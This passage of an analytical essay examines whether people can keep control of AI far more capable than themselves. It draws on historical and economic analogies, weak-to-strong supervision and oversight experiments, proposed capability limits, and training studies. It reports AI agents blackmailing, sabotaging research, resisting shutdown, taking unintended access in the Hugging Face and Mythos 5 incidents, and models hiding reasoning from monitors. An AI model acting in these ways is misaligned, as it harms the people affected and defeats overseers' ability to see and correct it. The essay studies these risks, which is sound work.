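The pauses are good evidence that a developer can still stop its strongest systems and will sometimes do so despite the drawbacks. They also fit Ngo's hope that visible misbehaviour by weaker systems would make people more cautious. They are much weaker evidence about the situation Christiano describes. OpenAI could halt its training runs for eleven days because hardly anyone outside the company depended on them daily. A government would find it harder to halt systems that ran its power stations, tax offices and army, even if every system obeyed the order to stop.

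## When less capable parties control more capable ones

Less capable people often direct more capable ones. Heirs employ fund managers, generals obey politicians who have never fought, and babies determine when their parents sleep. Critics offer such cases as counterexamples to the second-species argument, and the cases refute the strict law that the most capable party always has control. A defender can still claim that the more capable party has control when the gap in ability is very large. To judge that claim, we need to know what keeps the less capable party in control in each case, and whether it would still work if the gap were much wider.

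| Weaker and stronger party | What restrains the stronger party | Gap in ability | Could the stronger party leave, or unite with others like it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby and mother | Inbuilt concern | Very large | Yes, but few mothers want to |
| Manager and brilliant scientist, or voter and government | Law and the people who enforce it | Small between people, larger between a person and a state | Scientists can resign, and officials can join a coup |
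| Ruler and soldiers or experts | Dependence on the ruler for pay and status | Small, but the soldiers have the weapons | Yes, and soldiers often have |
| Person and superhuman software | Design | Enormous, but in a narrow field | No, because it has no aim that leaving would serve |
| Parasite and host | Manipulation of the host's body or behaviour | Very large | The host rarely detects the cause |

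### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother was the only example he could cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. According to Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025), Hinton proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct" instead of trying to dominate it. He expected a superintelligence to want to survive and gain more control, and thought it could manage people the way an adult manages a three-year-old with sweets. He preferred AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

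The example of a baby controlling its mother is weaker than it sounds, because the baby mostly gets care. It can make her get up at three in the morning, but she decides where they live, what it eats and whether it is vaccinated. If AI systems treated people this way, people might do very well, but they would have lost control of their future. Hinton seems to accept this. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Entrepreneur, and neither outcome leaves people in charge. Babies also grow up and take over their own affairs, but Hinton's proposal includes no equivalent for humanity.

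It is also unclear how anyone would build a maternal instinct into a machine, and Hinton said he did not know how to do it technically. Mothers care for their babies because natural selection favoured animals that looked after their own young. Even so, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented many societies in which mothers abandoned newborns when food or help was scarce. Parents can also care for the wrong young. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, partly because its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood. An AI that learned to care for people might likewise care for something that only resembled them in training. That would be a serious problem if people had no more power to replace the AI than a baby has to replace its mother.

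Other researchers disliked Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother and people to her baby. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own, in which an AI can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within built-in guardrails. His two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. Hinton had rejected submission as unworkable, and it doesn't fit his comparison, because a mother who submitted to her baby would not keep it alive for long.

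### Managers, voters and the law

LeCun's favourite counterexample is the workplace. He has often said that the cleverest people are rarely in charge, and that he is used to managing researchers who are smarter than he is. He expects everyone to direct a staff of clever AI systems in the same way.

A manager relies on outside institutions, rather than personal ability, to control a brilliant scientist. If the scientist tried to empty the laboratory's bank account, the manager could call on the bank, the police and the courts, which together are far stronger than any scientist. The scientist also wants a salary and a reputation. The manager's control is limited, and either of them can end the arrangement. When the state removes the option of leaving, control becomes harsher but still doesn't require cleverer controllers. Stalin's secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev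 in 1937, and he designed a successful bomber while held by guards who didn't need to understand aerodynamics.

AI Impacts makes a similar point about companies, which are more competent than any individual but don't usually overpower their customers. People keep track of which companies they can trust, and companies compete for their business. The same might be true of AI systems. But companies behave well largely because states make them, and some have behaved badly where no state restrained them. By the early nineteenth century the British East India Company had a private army of about 200,000 men and governed much of India. Parliament was slow to restrain it and did not end its rule until 1858.

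A government is much more capable than any voter, and the people who enforce the law work for it. Voters can still remove it because officials, judges and soldiers are citizens too, and enough of them will usually refuse to help a leader who ignores an election. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. The unit's men were better armed and trained than the crowd outside, but they did not want to shoot their fellow citizens.

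Law can restrain AI systems only if its human and AI enforcers are collectively stronger than any group of AIs that might work together to break it.

### Rulers and the soldiers they pay

Armies are a harder test of whether a less capable party can control a more capable one, because soldiers can act together. A king could not defeat his own army by himself. It obeys him only because he provides its pay, rank and supplies, and because each soldier expects the others to obey. This arrangement can last for centuries, but it can also collapse within hours.

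The sultans of Egypt tried to keep control of their soldiers by shaping how they grew up. They bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppe, converted them to Islam, and trained them as cavalry who owed everything to their master. These soldiers, called mamluks, were probably the best in the region, and many were intensely loyal to the man who had bought them, but not to his son. In 1250, soon after Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died, his mamluks murdered his heir. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

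The Mamluks were people with ordinary ambitions, so their case is not direct evidence about AI. But it does show that dependence restrains a stronger party only while the dependence lasts. AI systems depend on people for electricity and chips. That dependence would likewise weaken as machines took over those industries, and people would have commercial reasons to automate them.

### Software and parasites

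The widest gaps in ability are between people and their software. People can stop AlphaGo or a chess program whenever they like because it was designed only to choose moves in a game. This is a counterexample to the claim that superior ability always brings control, and it would reassure us about AGI if developers could build AGI with equally narrow aims. Agents that run businesses or carry out long research projects are already less like a chess program.

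Parasites can control more capable hosts without any intelligence of their own. One fungus makes carpenter ants leave their nest, climb a plant and bite into it, and the ants die there in conditions that suit the fungus. The gap in capability is wide, since an ant has a brain and the fungus does not. The fungus succeeds by acting directly on the ant's body, so the ant has no chance to use its intelligence against it.

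People have similar access to AI systems. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened one internal feature of a Claude model, and the model began to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost any question. A developer who could find and adjust the features for deceit or ambition would not need to persuade the system to behave differently. But the fungus had millions of years to adapt to one kind of slowly changing ant, while AI developers replace their models every few months. An AI that helped to design its successor might also learn more about its own workings than its overseers knew.

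### What economists know about delegation

Economists have studied a general version of this problem for decades. They call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows things that the principal doesn't, and can profit from them. For example, a garage may replace a part that would have lasted for years, because the driver can't tell. Economists call the extra gain an agent makes this way an agency rent.

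The economist Robin Hanson thinks this literature gives little support for an AI catastrophe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, he criticises Paul Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems gradually gain influence because people give them work. Hanson expects the losses from imperfect delegation to grow roughly in proportion to the work done. If AI lets people do twice as much, they lose about twice as much to their agents and still come out ahead. He sees no evidence in the research that smarter agents are worse for the principal, other things being equal. Many of the models already assume agents who reason perfectly in every situation, and the agents' rents in them are typically modest.

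Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who must hire people to manage a kingdom. He doubts that the child would be worse off with abler candidates. History offers examples on both sides. Louis XIV of France became king at four, and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him, amassed one of the largest private fortunes in the country, and left the king secure on his throne. Mazarin's fortune was an agency rent that France could afford. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in April 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, had taken the crown by the end of June, and Edward was never seen again after that summer. The difference probably had less to do with the two men's intelligence than with what each could gain. Mazarin was a foreign-born cardinal with no claim to the throne, while Richard was a royal duke who could call on northern troops.

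Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied to Hanson in 2020 after searching the literature and consulting economists who work on contracts. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, which is the situation that matters for AI. They also noted that most models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about actions that nobody has foreseen, so these models rule out that danger by assumption and can't be evidence against it. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also reverse its results, so economists can't safely apply them to a new case.

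Carlier and Davidson also thought that Hanson had misread Christiano. Rents measure what an agent takes while doing the job, and Christiano told them that his scenario does not need these to be unusually high. In that scenario, the harm comes later, when AI systems use the wealth and influence they have saved. Similarly, a model of gardening contracts would not include the loss if a gardener spent his wages on a gun and shot his employer.

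The philosopher Stuart Armstrong objected instead that agents in these models keep to their contracts because courts enforce them. Carlier and Davidson were less worried about this because they thought people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. That seems too confident, since people might discover they couldn't enforce the agreements only after coming to depend on the systems, or might keep using them because their competitors did.

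Hanson answered that critics can always complain that a theory has not covered their case. But the complaint is fair here, because the missing case is the one in dispute. His own list of things that make delegation harder also gives some reason for concern, since it includes agents who can hide what they know and do, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did both to some extent.

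Economists' tools may still be useful even if their existing results are not. Carlier and Davidson suggested using new models to estimate the rents AI agents could gain, which harder tasks would raise and competition between easily copied systems would lower. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the framework to scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues a goal of its own, and argues that economists had already defined several tactics that AI researchers recently named.

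### Gans's machine that holds back

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, applies the theory of delegation to Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which might seize all the world's resources to do so. Gans argues that such an AI could face the same control problem as the people who built it, and might therefore decide not to seek power.

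His model is a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. Human strength runs from 0 to 1, and nobody can form alliances. Suppose the AI can buy strength *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*), and people of strength *s* own resources *f*(*s*). It can then take everything owned by people weaker than *y*. If, at every level of *s*, *f*(*s*) is greater than the extra cost of overpowering people of that strength, the AI keeps buying strength until it owns everything, which is the catastrophe Bostrom describes.

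Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on another AI with a specialised goal, and only an AI that specialises in gaining power can gain it. The paperclip AI starts with no strength, so a power-seeking offspring would be stronger than its parent and would want its resources. The parent foresees that it would end up with no paperclips, so it switches on only research AIs, which can invent better ways to make paperclips but can't take anything by force. The research AIs refuse to create a power-seeking AI for the same reason. The paperclip AI gets its wire through voluntary trade, and people are no worse off.

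The main weakness, which Gans points out himself, is that if an AI can learn to gain power while keeping its original goal, it needs no separate offspring and the danger returns. He says his paper cannot answer whether an AI can do this. An AI might also run more copies of itself, which would share its goal more closely than a specialist would.

The result also depends on the parent being certain to lose. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips without creating a powerful offspring. If it creates one, the offspring has a chance *q* of being loyal and making a million paperclips, and otherwise the parent gets none. Creating the offspring is worth 1,000,000 × *q* paperclips on average, so an AI that simply maximises the expected number will do it whenever *q* is above one in 10,000. An AI that expected people to switch it off soon would expect to make fewer paperclips on its own, so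 it would accept an even lower *q*.

People are in this position now, so their behavior gives some evidence of how intelligent agents act in it. Many AI developers believe they may be creating something they can't control, and they continue partly because they expect their rivals to continue if they stop. The machine in Gans's model has no rivals, but competition among several AIs might lead each to create an AI it would otherwise consider too risky.

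### Weak supervisors and strong models

Researchers can also study the gap by letting a weak AI model stand in for people and a stronger one stand in for a superintelligence. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiments of this kind in December 2023. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model on these labels, including the mistakes. They wanted to know whether the larger model would copy the small model's errors or outperform it.

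They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 70, and the student would have scored 80 with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. It typically recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also trained it to favour its own confident answers over its teacher's. Simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how developers train assistants.

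The success on language tasks was encouraging because it suggested that a supervisor doesn't have to know all the answers. But GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about such tasks, so poor labels may have been enough to bring out abilities it already had. A superintelligence might have knowledge that no human has written down. More importantly, the experiments tested whether a weak supervisor can teach a model that has no reason to mislead it, and a misaligned AI might have such a reason.

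In 2025, Josh Engels, Max Tegmark and two colleagues at MIT used four games to study how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one that is working against it. They estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger AI was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. A chess player with that lead scores about ten points out of eleven. Even with the best chain of intermediate models, each checking the next, the estimated success rate was about 52 per cent in debates, 14 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10 per cent in finding a flaw planted in computer code and 9 per cent in a war game. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

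These are stylised games, and a real overseer could inspect a model's internals or test it many times before giving it any power. The results still support the weaker law that a defender of the second-species argument needs, at least for contests where the stronger side wants to win and the weaker side has only its own intelligence to rely on. They also suggest that the kind of task matters a great deal. A judge who hears two able debaters can use each one's skill against the other, just as a manager can ask one scientist to check another's work.

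That method needs AIs that make different mistakes. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models grew more capable, and that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves.

### A limit on the gap

If control becomes harder as the gap in ability widens, people could try to limit the gap. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Their reason, as quoted in Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is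 that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They therefore accept much of the second-species argument, including the claim that people may be unable to keep control of an AI even if its motives are good.

OpenAI suggests defining the limit by perplexity, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. If a model gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that this measure has remained useful while many benchmarks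 have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who prefers a perplexity limit to a limit on computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computers more efficiently.

Perplexity is an odd way to compare AI with people, however. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next word in passages of text, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure AI passed human ability years ago, when it posed no threat to human control. A limit on perplexity could slow AI progress, but perplexity does not measure how far ahead of people a system is at planning, persuasion or deceit.

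Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to relying on loss. One, made in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. According to figures in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable model.

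Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing the training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would be bad at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing development.

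Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring matters most for human control, because an overseer much less capable than a system in most respects can still stop it, as long as the overseer can see what it is doing.

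A limit of this kind has an advantage over the other ways of controlling a superintelligence because it would have to restrain only AI companies, which are groups of people, and governments have long experience of making companies obey rules. But someone would have to enforce it, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke it.

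## How trained AI systems differ from a rival species

People could limit how far AI exceeds human ability only because they are the ones building it. Gorillas had no say in how intelligent humans became. The gorilla analogy leaves out this difference and several others, some of which strengthen the argument for AI risk while others weaken it.

### Who steers the process

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggestive but far from conclusive. For example, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. He considers it more important that people will control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He leaves open whether that control will be enough.

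How much trained AI systems differ from a rival species depends on how firmly training can fix their motives. People have often argued about this by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they use contraception, and Ngo drew the pessimistic lesson that a process can select strongly for one thing and still produce a creature that wants something else.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution and training are too different for this lesson to carry over. Evolution can change only genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds pleasant. Each person then learns for decades without further adjustment from evolution. Training repeatedly changes the network itself, so it is closer to the learning that happens within one person's lifetime. In Pope's example, people love ice cream because they ate some and their brains rewarded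 them for it, not because some instinct from the savannah misfired unpredictably. A developer who doesn't want a machine to love ice cream can therefore avoid rewarding it for eating any.

In "AI is easy to control" (2023), Pope and Nora Belrose, of the AI research group EleutherAI, added that parents and schools raise mostly decent adults even though they can influence a child's brain only from outside. But developers can read and change every number in a network, and the training procedure calculates which small change to each connection would improve the score. Belrose and Pope expect training to remove scheming, because scheming takes up capacity the network could use for its task. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent.

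Pope's objection seriously weakens the contraception story, which shows at most that such a mismatch can happen. The claim about scheming is weaker, because training acts only on what affects the score and so puts little pressure on a hidden aim that rarely comes into play and barely lowers the score. The ice cream example also implies that developers must notice everything they are rewarding, which is hard. Anthropic has already traced some of its models' misbehaviour to faulty training exercises.

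### What AI takes from people

Unlike early humans, AI models learn most of what they know from the species they might displace. Belrose and Pope think this helps, because moral judgements run through so much human writing that a model learns what people value before it can do anything dangerous. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, offers some support in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models fairly well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would, though he thinks it would be close. He is still very worried about future models.

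Human writing also describes blackmail, conquest and machines that turn on their makers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in a test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treats such a scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, a theory of why training tends to produce human-like AIs, a network learns to imitate many characters and later training selects one of them. If that is right, learning from people makes complete indifference to human concerns less likely, but the characters a network learns to imitate include villains.

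AIs did not evolve to survive and reproduce, so they lack one source of the desire to dominate. An AI can still resist being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing its task. AI models also undergo a kind of selection, since companies build on the ones that customers like and retire the rest. For now, this selection mostly favours useful and agreeable models. If models began to influence which successors people build, it could also favour models that promote others like themselves.

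### Inspecting, altering and stopping AI

Developers can record everything that happens in a network, but they have trouble interpreting the record. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own AI works. He considers this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

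One partial substitute is to read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why this has worked there. The company rewards a model for its results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct reason to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. But he reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

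*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read a network's internal activity directly. Being able to inspect AIs weakens the second-species argument, but reading their written reasoning, the most convenient way to inspect them, works less well as they become more capable.

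Developers can change an AI more easily than they can understand it. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude retrained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy, and for all ten it found fixes that did not make the models less capable. However, a better benchmark score doesn't prove that a model will behave better elsewhere. Developers can also stop their systems, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, at least until too many people rely on them.

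### Dependence, copying and speed

Humans did not need gorillas to keep them alive, whereas an AI that got rid of people today would soon run out of electricity and chips. This makes a sudden, violent takeover much less attractive to an AI that plans ahead, though such an AI could still wait until robots can replace human workers.

The speed of computers and the ease of copying software strengthen the argument. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, notes that brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. That doesn't mean an AI thinks that much faster, because it needs a huge number of operations to produce each word. Signals also travel about a million times faster through optical cable than along nerves.

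Copying probably matters more than speed. A company can copy a trained model as fast as it can get computers to run the copies, and each copy will have any fault that was in the original's motives.

Copying also helps overseers. UK AISI could repeatedly return Mythos 5 to the moment before its attack and change what the model knew each time, which detectives can't do with a human suspect.

### AI as a normal technology

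The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the comparison with a species is mistaken. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Electricity hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

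Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the word "intelligence". They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people gained it mostly through knowledge and tools, of which AI is another. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They grant that chess is an exception, because a person using a chess program can do little better than play its recommended moves, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. For instance, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

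Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable. They divide the route to disaster into two steps: capable systems gain power, then escape control. Many safety researchers concentrate on giving powerful systems good motives, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop systems from gaining so much power. Engineers already know how to restrict a program to the files it needs, halt it automatically when it crosses some threshold, and make its actions reversible. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its developers would redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

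In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think the market often rewards companies that are cautious about safety. The self-driving car company Waymo was careful and did well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that this did not happen with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might yet show the true risk to be zero. Its example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements effectively ruled out an impact.

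The paperclip example is much less persuasive about a machine that understands what people mean, and behaves well during its trial period because it knows it is being tested, than about one too stupid to understand. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem and that better AI also helps people detect it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in a case for continued human control because armies have strong reasons to hand decisions over to AI quickly.

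The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology. It happened during testing, before slow adoption could act as a brake, and the agents took access that nobody had meant to give them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. They maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and point out that the agents were discovered while still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

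They are now "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability, given the right investments and policies. This is compatible with Ngo's claim, which assumed no concerted effort to prevent disaster. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much effort is needed and whether companies will make it.

### Grown more than designed

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, Thompson accepts that AI will change the economy slowly but regards its risks as abnormal, because they can emerge without even the developers knowing. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build up society's defences than restrict what companies can release. But they concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An AI that escaped from its developer could also do harm before organisations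 adopted it.

Pachocki explains that AI often surprises its developers because it is "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple improvement step an enormous number of times, producing a system too complex for anyone to describe fully. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do with brains. Developers choose the data and the scoring, but they don't write the system's motives.

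His main worry is generalisation, or how an AI will behave in situations unlike those in its training. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this, and he doubts anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers can reward good behaviour while a model learns to do tasks, usually by having another AI grade its actions against written principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the graders cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people, but they still broke into computers, which violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

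Another method draws on the good characters a model has already learned about from human writing. Pachocki worries that hard training on difficult goals can weaken their influence, until the model adapts its decent-sounding thoughts to fit whatever goal it is pursuing. UK AISI's researchers described much the same thing in Mythos 5.

Pachocki expects something closer to a rival than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He thinks some agents will pursue their own goals and will bargain with, trick or blackmail people. He also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

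An AI that is grown rather than designed won't necessarily escape human control. People can control things they don't understand. Brewers managed yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. But an AI, unlike yeast, might work out what people want from it and behave differently when they are watching.

### Can training shape character?

Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They started from the blackmail cases in *Agentic Misalignment*. They gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model had finished its pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so it could not have read about that test.

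| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| A small set of conversations in which the AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

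Surprisingly, the advice conversations worked just as well, although the largest set had about 28 times as much text. They also didn't resemble the tests, since a human faced the dilemma and the AI took no action. The model trained on them did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Most of the effect depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

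In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements like this lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on cases like the tests was much less successful than the test scores suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

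These results support Belrose and Pope's argument. With few resources, people can change how a model behaves in situations they never showed it by teaching it reasons for the behaviour they want. Chimpanzees had no comparable control over how humans evolved. But in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

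Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 was therefore presumably trained with them, yet it still attacked outsiders in most of UK AISI's simulated runs. Newer Claude models did much better in tests, though they may have recognised them as such. Anthropic can often fix a fault once it has found one, and some fixes generalise further than expected, but nobody can yet predict how far. Developers also can't realistically rehearse the situation that matters most for the second-species argument, in which an AI has a real chance to take power.

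### Foxes and their breeders

If people shape AI on purpose, domestication may be a better comparison than the rise of a rival species. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms at an institute in Novosibirsk. His team tested how the foxes reacted to a human hand and bred only the tamest, at most a fifth of them. They did not train the foxes, so that any change would come from breeding. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 that 18 per cent of cubs in the tenth generation were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking people's hands. After 40 years the figure was 70 to 80 per cent.

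Popular accounts often describe Belyaev's experiment as turning wild foxes into pets within a few decades. Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected in 2019 that his foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had been breeding them since the late nineteenth century. Some of those earlier foxes were already friendly, and some had the white patches that other scientists had taken for a side effect of selecting for tameness. The main result for AI still holds, because selection made the foxes much tamer even though Belyaev knew almost nothing about the genes involved. The criticism also suggests that the starting stock matters, and AI developers likewise start with models that have already learned a good deal of human decency from their training text.

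Wolves are dangerous to people and most dogs are not, so domestication is a counterexample to the claim that a powerful new creature will be hostile by default. But in every case the breeder was smarter than the animal. A fox cannot know that the hand in its cage is a test. If it could, a fox that hated people might lick the hand to survive, and the breeder would be selecting for pretence as well as tameness. Belyaev also selected his foxes only for tameness, whereas AI developers want systems that complete hard tasks, and sometimes the quickest way to complete one is to break a rule.

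AI systems have begun to help shape the next generation of AI, much as a clever enough animal might help choose which of its kind to breed. In Anthropic's experiment on ten kinds of failure, for example, Claude carried out the retraining. A well-disposed AI could do far more of this work than people have the patience for. If the AI is not well disposed, people may have trouble noticing which traits it is selecting for.

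Selection by people also ends when an animal escapes. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago. Many went wild, and since then they have been shaped mostly by natural selection. Australians eventually built a fence more than 5,000 kilometres long to keep dingoes away from sheep.

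## What control over humanity's future means and whether humans have it

According to the second-species argument, humans will lose control of their future, which is possible only if they have it now. Whether they do depends on what "control" means. Many of the largest results of human action came about without anyone choosing them. For example, the people who brought dogs to Australia did not mean to populate the continent with dingoes.

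### Four meanings of control

Climate change is a good test of whether humans control their future, because they are causing it and hardly any of them want it. We can ask whether they have each of four kinds of control over it: supremacy, influence, joint action and correction.

Humans have supremacy if no other species can overrule them. They have it on climate, since only other people can stop someone from closing a coal mine. But supremacy doesn't ensure that people get what they want, just as having no rival for the steering wheel doesn't keep a sleeping driver on the road.

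Humans have influence if some of their choices affect the long run. They clearly do, because part of the carbon dioxide from today's power stations will stay in the air for thousands of years. Even gorillas have some influence, because they spread the seeds of forest trees. But influence can be accidental. In June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turning in Sarajevo and stopped near the man who then shot the archduke. Gilman, in *Thinking Historically about the Future*, argues that history combines structure, deliberate action and chance, so it would turn out differently if we could run it again. The driver may therefore have changed the twentieth century without controlling it.

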